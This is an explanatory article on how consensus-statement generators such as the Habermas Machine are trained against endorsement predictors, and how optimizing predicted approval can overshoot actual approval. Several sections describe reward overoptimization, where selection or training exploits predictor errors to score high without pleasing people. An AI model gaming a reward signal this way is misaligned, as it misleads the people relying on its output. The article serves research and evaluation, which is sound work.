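# Overoptimization of predicted approval in the training of consensus statement generators

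## How consensus statement generators are trained, and how the training target can fail

A consensus statement generator is a language model that takes in a group's written opinions and drafts a short text that the members should be able to endorse despite their differences. Its developers usually tune it using a second model, which predicts how much each member would agree with a given draft. Predictions are faster to obtain than people's own ratings, so the system is trained to maximize predicted agreement. If this goes too far, predicted agreement can keep rising while the agreement that people report levels off or drops, which researchers call overoptimization.

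Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked small groups of people in the United Kingdom whether to lower the speed limit on roads. They gave a language model three opinions from one group. The first participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The second fully supported lower limits because slower driving would cut pollution, tyre dust and deaths, and would add little to journey times. The third thought the limits were mostly right and approved of the reductions around schools and parks. The model returned three sentences, which stated that speed limits are currently appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter where there are many pedestrians, for instance near schools, and that people need more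 education about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

Bakker and colleagues picked this example at random from the statements on questions that had divided a group, so it should be fairly typical. Two of the three people wanted at least some limits lowered, but the statement calls the limits appropriate. None of the three had asked for an education campaign.

### From opinions to a chosen statement

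In these experiments, each group had four or five members, who first had five minutes each to type an opinion of between 10 and 200 words. The statement generator then receives the question and the opinions in its prompt and drafts several candidate statements. It picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt yields a different draft every time. Bakker and colleagues also shuffled the order of the opinions between drafts for more variety. Sometimes they silently left one or two members' opinions out of the prompt, which is why the speed-limit statement is based on three opinions although the group was larger.

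The next component, the endorsement predictor, is a reward model. Developers train reward models on human judgments to give a text a single score for how well people would receive it. The endorsement predictor takes the question, one member's opinion and one draft, and scores how far a person with that opinion would agree with the draft. Five members and sixteen drafts produce eighty scores. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this table of people against statements a "will matrix", and notes that the system infers the table, whereas other deliberation tools ask people to fill it in. Inferring it saves members time, since Bakker and colleagues allowed their participants about a minute per statement, and rating sixteen drafts at that pace would take each member about a quarter of an hour per question.

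The scores for each draft then have to become one number for the group, its predicted approval. Bakker and colleagues used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of member $i$, $n$ is the number of members, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality between them. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the plain average. At $\alpha = 1$ the expression above is undefined, and the geometric mean is used instead. As $\alpha$ increases toward infinity, the result approaches the lowest predicted agreement of any member.

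The choice of formula can change which statement wins. On whether to ban smoking in the home, four people rated one statement 5, 7, 3 and 7 on a seven-point scale of agreement. The average is 5.5, the geometric mean about 5.2 and the minimum 3. A rival draft that all four rated 5 would lose on the average and the geometric mean and win on the minimum. But when Bakker and colleagues let three versions of the formula each choose statements and showed the results to people, they found no reliable difference in the average or the lowest rating. They suspect that choosing by the average already raises the least satisfied member's rating, so the formulas mostly give similar results.

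The system then keeps the draft with the highest predicted approval, a procedure called best-of-n selection, where n is the number of drafts. Finally, the members read the chosen statement and rate how much they agree with it. These ratings are the actual approval, and collecting them is the only step that tests the prediction.

### Two systems tested on people

Bakker and colleagues built both their generator and their endorsement predictor from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They chose the best of sixteen drafts. They trained the generator by supervised fine-tuning, which means taking a model that can already produce general text and training it further on examples of the desired output, until similar output becomes more likely. Participants rated the model's own early drafts, the better ones became the training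 examples, and the improved generator then produced drafts for a second round of ratings. The researchers stopped after two rounds, with 3,880 examples, because data collection was expensive and the second round had brought only a small gain.

Two years later, much the same team published a successor in *Science*, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that people will reach agreement if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions. The experiments involved 5,734 participants. The generator was again a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and again wrote sixteen drafts, but the predictor had shrunk to 1.4 billion parameters, a fiftieth of the generator's size.

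The larger change was in how the system combined the scores. The Habermas Machine turns each member's predicted scores into a ranking of the drafts and uses these rankings as ballots in a simulated election. It counts the ballots by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs. Near-identical candidates do not split the vote under this rule, which is useful when one model has written all of them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system moved away from averages because an average assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be weighed against another's, and because it may reward participants who exaggerate. Rankings also limit the effect of a single bad prediction, since an absurdly high score for one member can only put a draft at the top of that member's ballot. They do not protect against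 a mistake that the predictor makes about everyone.

People have more say in the Habermas Machine than in the earlier system. In the main experiments, participants ranked several statements that had won simulated elections. They then wrote critiques of the top-ranked statement, the generator used the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants ranked those too. At the end, they chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one. Participants in three separate cohorts preferred the revision 64% to 68% of the time.

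Tessler and colleagues also compared the machine with human mediators, using 75 groups of six in which one randomly chosen member acted as mediator. The mediators received training and the promise of a generous bonus for each statement their group liked best. The other members then saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator, with no critique round. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. Length explains part of the machine's advantage, since its statements averaged about 126 words and the mediators' 105, but the difference in endorsement remained after controlling for length.

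This is good evidence that the system earns actual approval from real groups, at least compared with motivated amateurs; the study did not test professional mediators. It is weaker evidence on whether approval is the right target, because the bonus also rewarded the human mediators for winning approval.

Other designs have followed. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives take part on people's behalf and can write candidate statements, while the Schulze method still picks the winner. The method in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) builds the statement piece by piece instead of choosing among finished drafts, and searches for the continuation that best serves the least satisfied member. Blair and Larson report better results for that member than the Habermas Machine achieves, but language models standing in for the members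 supplied the scores, so the results don't show whether people would agree.

### What the training optimizes

Bakker and colleagues and the *Science* article both describe training the generator by supervised fine-tuning and then selecting among its drafts. Neither describes reinforcement learning against the predictor, in which the generator writes a statement, the predictor scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring statements more probable, over many repetitions. Bakker and colleagues chose selection because other researchers had found that picking the best of several drafts does as well as reinforcement learning or better, and because it lets an operator switch to a different welfare formula without retraining. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) does apply reinforcement learning to AI-written consensus, but to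 make it resist text that attackers craft to sway the outcome.

What the generator learned therefore depended on which drafts went into the fine-tuning data. Bakker and colleagues kept drafts that participants had rated highly for quality. Their main text puts the cut-off at an average of 6 out of 7, but the more detailed appendix gives above 5 for the training examples and above 6 for the examples used to check progress. They ignored the ratings for agreement because they wanted the generator to keep producing drafts that take different stances, which would give the selection step a range to choose from. This reasoning is sound, because a generator trained on statements that earlier groups had agreed with would lean towards those groups' positions, and a new group with other opinions would find fewer drafts to suit it.

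The separation was not perfect. Bakker and colleagues concede that people may use "quality" as a proxy for agreement, in which case filtering by quality also selected partly for agreement. In the second round, the predictor also chose which drafts participants saw, so it had already screened the examples used in the final fine-tuning. The predictor therefore had some influence on the generator's parameters, although human quality ratings also determined which examples were kept. The researchers liken their loop to expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning that alternates between selecting a model's better outputs and retraining the model on them.

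To say how hard a system has optimized, one needs a measure of how far the generator has moved. The usual starting point is the reference model, the generator as it was before any optimization against the predictor. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

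The KL divergence measures how much more probable the statements $x$ written by the optimized generator $\pi$ are under $\pi$ than under the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average logarithm of that probability ratio, in nats. It is zero if the generator has not changed. If every statement the optimized generator writes is twenty times as probable as before, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3 nats. For best-of-n selection, it compares the selected statements with the drafts before selection. With sixteen drafts the divergence stays small, because selection can only return a text that the reference model has just written. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and can produce statements that the reference model would almost never write.

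Distance matters because of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that tracks a goal well enough tends to stop tracking it once people or algorithms optimize for the measure. A predictor trained on ordinary drafts may rank such drafts tolerably well, but the harder a system searches for high scores, the more likely it is to find statements that score high because the predictor is wrong about them.

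Suppose a team optimizes a generator in three stages and puts the predictor's scores on the same seven-point scale as people's ratings. In this hypothetical example, predicted approval rises from 5.2 to 5.8 to 6.3, while the group's actual ratings rise from 5.1 to 5.5 and then fall to 5.3. The approval gap, predicted minus actual approval, widens from 0.1 to 0.3 to 1.0. A gap alone doesn't prove overoptimization. At the second stage the predictor overestimates approval somewhat, but the group still rates the statements higher than before. The third stage is overoptimization because the group's ratings fall, and a team that tracked only predicted approval would miss this because that score is still rising.

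### Two different failures

In the invented example, members agree with the statement less than the predictor's scores indicated, and say so when asked. The speed-limit statement suggests how this might happen. It mentions pollution and fuel efficiency, which the second participant wrote about, but rejects the lower limits that participant wanted. A predictor that relied on shared vocabulary would predict approval here and could be wrong. This is conjecture about one case, but Tessler and colleagues, who developed the Habermas Machine, write in their 2026 essay that any model is unlikely ever to predict people's preferences perfectly, and that errors that subtly skew the output are hard to rule out. For example, if the training data came from a very homogeneous group, the predictor may be less accurate for everybody outside it.

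A statement can also get worse, by becoming less informative or less true, even when the predictor is right and the members do approve. The approval gap is then zero, so asking people whether they agree will not reveal the problem. The same essay warns that scaling up to large groups and optimizing for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". *Agora* (2026), a project that teaches consensus-finding with AI personas, uses a scoring rubric that rates a statement's quality separately from its popular support. The rubric's example is "the wage should be fair", which many people can support because it commits them to nothing. A proposal with a concrete mechanism and a clear stance may win less support and still score higher on quality.

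A generator can also win approval with statements that appeal to people in general but don't reflect the group's own opinions. To test whether their model had learned to do this, Bakker and colleagues silently left some members' opinions out of its input. Those members agreed less with the resulting statements, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same as the other members did, so the statements did depend on who was in the group.

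However, a statement can depend on the group's opinions without synthesizing them fairly. When asked whether the government should subsidize house prices, one participant gave an opinion that the system repeated almost word for word, including a sentence in the first person singular, after a new opening that begins "We believe". Another member of that group had answered the question with an unqualified no.

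Evidence from the Habermas Machine is somewhat reassuring about informativeness. A panel of 155 outside raters judged its statements clearer and more informative than those of the human mediators, and Tessler and colleagues found no difference in how fairly the two summarized the opinions. However, these results come from small groups and a choice among sixteen drafts, which is light optimization. They also don't measure whether the statements are true. The Habermas Machine does no fact-checking, and its developers acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. If all five members of a group believe the same wrong figure for road deaths, a statement that repeats it can win unanimous approval, just as the predictor correctly forecast.

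## Training and checking the endorsement predictor

Developers train the endorsement predictor on ratings that earlier participants gave to earlier drafts. Before training, they exclude some raters and many of the ratings, and these choices affect which mistakes the predictor makes.

### From ratings to pairs

In the training sessions that Bakker and colleagues ran, each participant rated six drafts per question for agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They then rated all six again in a new random order, so that the researchers could spot people who were answering carelessly. The researchers measured each person's consistency with a linearly weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

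$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

$D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average distance in points between a person's two ratings of the same draft. $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average distance after randomly pairing the person's first ratings with their second ratings. Someone who repeats every rating exactly scores 1, and someone who answers at random scores about 0. Bakker and colleagues discarded everyone who scored below 0.6, the value that separated two clusters of participants in the early data. They kept 1,028 of 1,524 people (67%).

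This filter probably removes some careful people too, because kappa depends on how much of the scale a person uses. Suppose a moderate participant rates six drafts 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5 and later rates the same drafts 4, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4. The average distance between the two ratings of a draft is 0.33 points, and chance would produce 0.5, so kappa is 0.33 and the researchers would drop this person. A participant with stronger reactions gives 1, 7, 2, 6, 3, 5 and then 2, 6, 2, 6, 4, 4. The average distance is 0.67 points, but chance would produce 2.22, so kappa is 0.70 and this person stays. If real participants resemble these invented ones, the predictor learns less from moderates than their share of the population would suggest.

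Bakker and colleagues then turned each remaining participant's ratings into comparisons between two drafts, so six drafts gave fifteen pairs. They removed every pair whose ratings differed by one point or less, according to the appendix, though the main text mentions only removing ties. They found that this made training faster and improved accuracy, even when the test pairs included one-point differences.

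The earlier question of whether to ban smoking in the home shows how the rule works. The four participants rated these three statements, among others, during the final evaluation:

| Participant's written opinion | A: no ban in the home | B: ban if children are present | C: ban in the home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A ban would be impossible to police | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2. The government has no place in people's homes | 7 | 6 | 3 |
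| 3. Smoking should be banned everywhere | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4. The home is private, but a ban around children is right | 7 | 4 | 3 |

If these were training data, each person would contribute two of their three pairs. Participant 3, for example, would contribute "C over A" and "C over B", but not the one-point preference for A over B. The table also shows why the predictor needs people's opinions as input, since participant 3 prefers C to A and the other three prefer A to C.

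Bakker and colleagues had 10,434 training pairs, 6,639 from the first round of data collection and 3,795 from the second. If 1,028 people each rated six drafts on each of four questions, they could have produced more than 60,000 pairs. The comparison is rough, because the researchers set aside a fifth of the questions for validation and some participants presumably did not finish, but it suggests that most pairs were too close in rating to use. Choosing the best of sixteen drafts by the same generator often means choosing between close drafts, and the predictor was not trained on such pairs.

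Removing close pairs can also make a predictor overconfident where people disagree. For example, 100 people with similar opinions might compare the same two drafts. Forty-five rate the first draft at least two points higher, fifteen rate the second at least two points higher, and forty rate the drafts one point apart, half of them in each direction. Overall, 65% prefer the first draft. But the filter keeps only the sixty people whose ratings differ by at least two points, and 75% of them prefer the first draft, so the predictor learns 75%.

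### How the predictor learns from a pair

To turn Chinchilla into a predictor, the researchers added one extra layer that outputs a single number for a question $q$, an opinion $o$ and a draft. For each training pair, let $s_w$ be the draft the person rated higher and $s_l$ the other. Training minimizes the pairwise cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(q,o,s_w) - r(q,o,s_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

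Here $r$ is the predictor's score, and $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into the probability that the person prefers $s_w$. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on ranking from paired comparisons.

Participant 3 preferred C to A. If the predictor scores C at 0.4 and A at 1.0 early in training, the difference is −0.6, so the predictor gives this preference a probability of 0.35, and the loss is 1.04. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. If the scores are later 1.5 for C and 0.3 for A, the difference is 1.2, the probability is 0.77 and the loss is 0.26.

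Because the loss depends only on differences, scores of 11.5 and 10.3 would give the same result. The raw scores therefore have no fixed zero and don't correspond to points on the seven-point scale. A pair rated 7 and 5 counts the same as a pair rated 7 and 1, since the label records only which draft was rated higher. A participant who dislikes all six drafts can teach the predictor the same ordering as one who likes them all, so the raw score alone isn't enough to tell whether a group will accept the winning draft.

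The scores have no fixed zero, which matters when a system combines them across people. Suppose one member's scores are 2 for draft A and 1 for draft B, and another member's are 1.5 and 3. Choosing the draft whose lowest score is highest picks A. Adding 2 to both of the first member's scores leaves the loss unchanged, but the lowest scores become 1.5 for A and 3 for B, so B wins. The average picks B either way, because a constant added for one member raises all drafts equally. Each member's ranking of the drafts also stays the same, which is another advantage of the simulated elections in the Habermas Machine. In practice one network scores everybody, so different members' scores are unlikely to shift this freely relative to each other, but the loss doesn't prevent it. Bakker and colleagues say that they assume comparability between people for simplicity.

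Fitting one number to comparisons also assumes that people's preferences are stable and consistent. But RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from an online textbook on training models with human feedback, notes that real preferences drift during and after labeling, depend on framing, and sometimes form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Opinions also drift during consensus-finding. Tessler and colleagues report that in 30.1% of deliberation rounds, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's. A predictor given only the opinion someone wrote at the start would miss this change.

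### How accurate the predictors are

Bakker and colleagues tested their predictor by measuring pairwise accuracy, which is how often the predictor gives the higher score to the draft that the person rated higher. They used ratings from their later evaluation sessions and left out only exact ties, so the test included the close pairs that training had omitted. They compared the predictor with six simple rules. One always chooses the longer draft. The other five choose the draft that shares more words or phrases with the person's opinion, and each counts the overlap differently.

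The predictor beat all six. This is some evidence that it does more than match vocabulary, although it may still rely on matching words for part of its accuracy. The smoking example shows that length is a weak guide, since C is the longest of the three drafts and only participant 3 liked it best.

The second round of data collection raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Each version of the predictor was trained only once, so there is no way to tell how much of that gain was luck. Pairs from the same six drafts overlap heavily, and the researchers had to stop training before one full pass through the data because the model had begun to overfit, or fit quirks of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Ratings from more people on more questions might therefore help more than one would expect from the small gain or the number of pairs.

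Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine's fine-tuned predictor with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and more modern Google model that they prompted without further training. Each model had to predict how participants would rank statements, given the question and each participant's opinion. Gemini beat chance but did clearly worse than the fine-tuned predictor, so training on this task evidently mattered more than size.

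Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, but newer general models still have difficulty predicting individual preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether models could pick the response that suits a particular user. The best frontier model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain. Size was again a poor guide to accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model beat the 20-billion-parameter version in all three domains.

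Some of the shortfall may come from inconsistency in people's ratings rather than from the models. Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, tried to predict which chatbot conversation people would prefer and found that accuracy levelled off at roughly 66% regardless of the predictor's design. This is a vendor's own research on a different task, but it shows why an accuracy figure needs a reference point. Bakker and colleagues' double ratings could supply one, because they show how often a person puts two drafts in the same order both times. A predictor with 70% accuracy is poor if people reproduce their own order 95% of the time, but close to the limit if they do so only 72% of the time.

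### Individual errors and shared errors

The predictor predicts a member's endorsement using only a short written opinion from that member. These opinions averaged 65 words in the Habermas Machine experiments. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that reward models are more likely to learn misleading shortcuts when they have little feedback from each user, and an endorsement predictor typically has no ratings from a new member.

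The smoking example shows that a person's written opinion can be a poor guide to how they will rate a draft. Participant 2 wrote that the government has no business regulating the home, yet gave a 6 to the draft that would ban smoking there when children are present. Participant 4 wrote that smoking should be banned around children, but gave the same draft only a 4. A reasonable reader of the two opinions would have guessed the reverse. Mistakes like these are individual errors, meaning errors about one person that give little indication of how the predictor will judge anyone else.

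One remedy is to ask members for more information. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes each person's preferences as a weighted mix of general features, so that a reward model can adapt quickly to a new individual. Its improvement over a model that treats everyone alike depended on how much the people in the training data disagreed. A consensus generator using this approach would ask each member to rate a few drafts before choosing one, which would use up some of the time that prediction was supposed to save.

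Other errors affect the predictions for everyone who reads a draft. The predictor might, for instance, give too much credit for a confident tone, and then it would overestimate approval of a confident draft whatever the members had written. Its training data make such shared errors likely in several ways:

- Nearly two thirds of Bakker and colleagues' training pairs came from the first round, when a prompted model without fine-tuning wrote the drafts. The predictor later had to judge drafts from a fine-tuned generator, which may differ in ways that few of the training examples cover.
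- All the raters were UK residents from an online recruitment platform who had passed the consistency filter, and people unlike them may react to drafts differently.
- Because the predictor reads one opinion at a time, it cannot tell whether a statement treats the other members fairly. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a statement because they think it reflects a fair process, even when it doesn't entirely match their own view.

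Both kinds of error fit into one equation. For member $i$ and statement $s$, with predictions and ratings on the same scale:

$$\text{predicted}_i(s) = \text{actual}_i(s) + b(s) + e_i(s)$$

Here $b(s)$ is the shared error and $e_i(s)$ is the individual error. If the individual errors are independent, averaging over $n$ members divides their variance by $n$ but does not change the variance of the shared error. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 points for the shared error and 0.8 for the individual errors. The shared error then accounts for 12% of the error variance in a prediction about one person, 41% in the average over a group of five, and 93% in the average over a hundred people.

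A test of predictions about individuals mostly measures errors that cancel out in a group average. It barely detects errors shared across members, which don't cancel and can make a single draft score too high with everyone at once. Individual errors still matter when the system chooses a statement by the predicted approval of the least satisfied member, because one wrong prediction can then decide the outcome. Many errors are partly shared. For example, a predictor that misreads one opponent of a policy will often misread the other opponents the same way, so those errors don't cancel.

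### Why accuracy on ordinary drafts is not enough

Pairwise accuracy counts all pairs equally, but the system shows people only the draft with the highest score. Sixteen drafts form 120 pairs, and only fifteen of them involve the winner. A predictor that puts the worst draft on top but orders the other fifteen perfectly gets 105 of the 120 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5%. A predictor that always puts the best draft on top but orders the rest at random averages about 56%. Real predictors are less extreme, but we can't tell from accuracy alone which of these two a predictor resembles more.

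Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether more accurate reward models produce better text for individual users. They used reward-guided decoding, in which a language model chooses each piece of text by adding the reward model's score to its own log-probability. They defined policy accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which this combined score is higher for the preferred text. Unlike ordinary accuracy, which measures the reward model alone, policy accuracy measures the whole system that generates the text.

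On a dataset of preferences between summaries, the two accuracies were only weakly related. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.08 and 0.31. One method had a reward model with 77% accuracy but a policy accuracy of 50% to 55%, below the 62% to 65% that the language models achieved without a reward model. Another method, LoRE, did well on both, with 83% and 81%.

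Rezk and colleagues also had models write titles for research abstracts and compared these with the researchers' own titles. With a 3-billion-parameter language model, two reward models with accuracies of 85% and 66% led to the same word overlap with the real titles. A third reward model scored the output it had guided higher than unguided output in 100% of cases, although overlap with the real titles had fallen slightly. Policy accuracy did not predict overlap either.

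These results apply only partly to consensus statements. Reward-guided decoding needs scores for unfinished text, which many reward models handle badly, as Rezk and colleagues acknowledge. Best-of-n selection avoids this problem by scoring finished drafts, so the findings are more relevant to designs that build the statement piece by piece, such as Blair and Larson's. Overlap with a real title is also a crude measure of what a person wants. But the 100% result is a warning for any design, because a team that evaluates its statements with the same predictor that selected them will tend to find that they have improved.

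*Elephant in the Room* (2024) compared a broad range of reward models on a cleaned dataset of general preferences and found that the better ones led to better-aligned language models. For consensus statements, Bakker and colleagues compared their full system with the same generator without selection. On questions that had divided a group, every member at least somewhat agreed with the full system's statement in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% without selection. Their predictor was therefore good enough to improve actual approval when it chose among sixteen drafts. However, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes from earlier research that high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee that a predictor is good enough for stronger optimization.

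A predictor can also have high average accuracy while failing completely on one kind of question. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers deliberately fine-tuned reward models on a narrow set of harmful preferences. Two of the resulting models scored harmful advice higher in 86% to 97% of held-out pairs on other subjects, yet their overall accuracy fell by less than 5.5 percentage points. Ordinary rating data is unlikely to cause so drastic a reversal, but a predictor that had learned the wrong preferences for a small group of people could also show little loss in average accuracy.

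### Checks to run before optimizing

Optimization favors the statements with the highest predicted approval, so a team should check the predictor's accuracy on those statements. The raw scores have no units, so the team first needs to fit a curve to real ratings that converts the scores to the seven-point scale. Using questions that were not used to fit the curve, it can then compare predicted and actual approval for the tenth of statements with the highest predictions. If the two match for middling statements but the top tenth averages 6.2 predicted and 5.6 actual, the predictor overestimates approval for the statements the system is most likely to choose.

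This check needs a lot of data. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, estimating the top tenth's actual approval with a standard error of 0.1 takes 225 independent ratings, or about 2,250 across all tenths. Ratings of the same statement are not independent, so the check needs more than that. The team should also compare averages for whole groups, because shared errors show up in those averages.

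A predictor can get a group's average endorsement right and still misjudge how the group will split. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses a set of reward functions and requires that, for any two responses, the share of functions that score one higher match the share of people who prefer it. An endorsement predictor can be tested in a similar way, by checking that when it predicts a 70% chance that people will prefer one draft to another, about 70% of them do, including on the close pairs missing from the training data.

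A team should report accuracy separately for people on different sides of a question. In the smoking example, a predictor that ignored all opinions and always preferred A to C would be right about three people out of four and wrong about the only supporter of a full ban. Bakker and colleagues asked participants for their position before they wrote anything, so data like theirs can be used for this check. The team can also swap the opinions of members who disagree and score the drafts again. If accuracy barely falls, the predictor is hardly using the opinions. The test should also include some of the people the consistency filter removed, because real groups will include people like them.

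Finally, the team can edit drafts in ways that change the style but not the position, such as restating a sentence or adding a polite opening. They can then compare the change in scores with the usual gap between the best and second-best drafts. If that gap is 0.2 and a polite opening adds 0.3, politeness can decide which draft wins. Edits that reverse the position with almost no change in wording, such as inserting "not", should change the scores a lot.

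Hand-written edits only find weaknesses that somebody thought of. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) automates the search by using the reward model to steer a language model towards texts that the reward model misjudges, without changing whether the texts are actually good or bad. Either way, some people have to rate both versions of each draft. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments responded to length, so a predictor that gives longer statements somewhat higher scores may be right. Only ratings can show whether its scores change more than people's opinions do.

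## Why the highest-scoring statement is overrated

Even if a predictor's errors average out to zero over all of a generator's drafts, the predictor will still overrate the draft it scores highest. A draft can score highest because people would like it or because the predictor errs in its favor, and usually both contribute. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calls this the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler (2006).

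In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had a language model answer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times. They kept the answer that a small reward model scored highest, then scored it again with a gold reward model, a much larger one that stood in for human judgment. With ten answers, the winner was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the small model and 0.48 on the gold model. With a hundred, the winner described a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the small model and −0.34 on the gold model.

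One riddle proves little, and the small model's top-scoring answer out of 30,000 was one about potholes that the gold model rated above the sponge. But the small model's highest score never fell as the pool grew, because adding answers to a pool can't lower the highest score in it. A rise in predicted approval as the pool grows is therefore no evidence that the statements are getting better.

### How much of a high score to believe

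Gao and colleagues work out the size of the effect in a simple case. Let $X$ be a draft's actual approval and $Z$ the predictor's error, so that the predicted score is $\hat{X} = X + Z$. If $X$ and $Z$ are independent and both follow normal distributions, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

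For example, suppose drafts average 4.5 points of actual approval with a variance of 1, and the prediction errors average zero with a variance of 1. The expected actual approval of a draft is then halfway between its predicted score and the 4.5 average, so a draft with a predicted score of 6.5 has an expected actual approval of 5.5. Drafts with an actual approval of 6.5 are rare and drafts nearer the average are common, so most drafts predicted to score 6.5 had an error that raised their score.

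Shrinking every draft's score toward the average by the same fraction makes the forecast more accurate but doesn't change which draft wins. If the predictor is less reliable for some drafts than for others, those drafts' scores shrink more, and the winner can change. For example, if true approval has a variance of 1 across drafts, a score 2.0 above average with an error variance of 0.2 shrinks to 1.67, while a score 2.3 above average with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.15.

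### From one reader to a group

Gao and colleagues consider one score per text. The extension to a group below is a derivation from their assumptions, and does not come from their paper or from an experiment. It starts from the earlier split of each prediction into actual approval, a shared error $b$ and an individual error $e_i$. Averaging over $n$ members gives a predicted approval $P$ for the group:

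$$P(s) = A(s) + b(s) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i(s)$$

Here $A$ is the group's average actual approval. If all the parts are normal and independent and the errors average zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid P] = \mu + (P-\mu)\,\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$$

where $\mu$ is the average approval of an unselected draft and each $\sigma^2$ is a variance across drafts. Only the last term in the denominator shrinks as the group grows.

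Suppose that in a group of five, actual approval has a variance of 1, the shared error 0.5 and each member's individual error 1. Averaging over the five members reduces the variance from individual errors to 0.2, so predicted approval has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7, and the fraction is 1/1.7, or 0.59. These numbers are invented but plausible. If one member's own approval also has a variance of 1, the predictor would correctly order about 72% of pairs of statements for that member, close to the accuracies that researchers report for predicting individual preferences.

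The winner's expected score depends on how far the best of $N$ random draws lies above the average. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) writes $M_N$ for the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution and notes that it is at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which grows very slowly. It is 1.77 for 16 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. Multiplying 1.77 by the standard deviation of predicted approval, $\sqrt{1.7}$, gives a winning score of 2.30, and multiplying that by 0.59 gives an actual approval of 1.35. All figures in the table are distances from the average draft, in standard deviations of actual approval:

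| Group size | Drafts | Predicted approval of the winner | Actual approval | Shared error | Individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 2.30 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 4.23 | 2.49 | 1.24 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 16 | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 3.97 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 0.01 |

With 500 members the individual errors almost disappear, but the shared error in the winning score rises slightly, because fewer other things separate the drafts' scores. A large group may do even worse than the table suggests. Members' reactions partly cancel in an average, so drafts probably differ less in actual approval when more people rate them. If the variance of actual approval fell to 0.5 in the group of 500, the fraction would be 0.50, lower than in the group of five.

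One possible shared error is scoring polished prose too highly. Bakker and colleagues report that the statements their predictor selected received more "excellent" ratings for quality than unselected drafts from the same generator. Readers evidently liked the writing, so a predictor should score polished prose somewhat higher, and it errs only if it raises the score by more than readers' approval justifies.

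The highest-scoring statement can be overrated even when there are only two to choose from. Suppose a system replaces a statement with a revision whenever the predictor scores the revision higher. If the revision is really 0.3 points worse and the error in the comparison has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the revision will still score higher about 16% of the time. In those cases, by a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the predictor overrates it by an average of 1.53 standard deviations, or 0.46 points. The Habermas Machine avoids this at its last step by having the members themselves choose.

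### When actual approval falls

In the worked example, actual approval keeps rising as the pool grows. The system gets 77% of the improvement a perfect predictor would bring, whether it chooses among 16 drafts or 1,000. The approval gap widens from 0.95 to 1.74 in the group of five, but this is not overoptimization. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only effect, the gold score would rise whenever the predicted score did. In their experiments the gold score eventually fell, so there must have been another effect.

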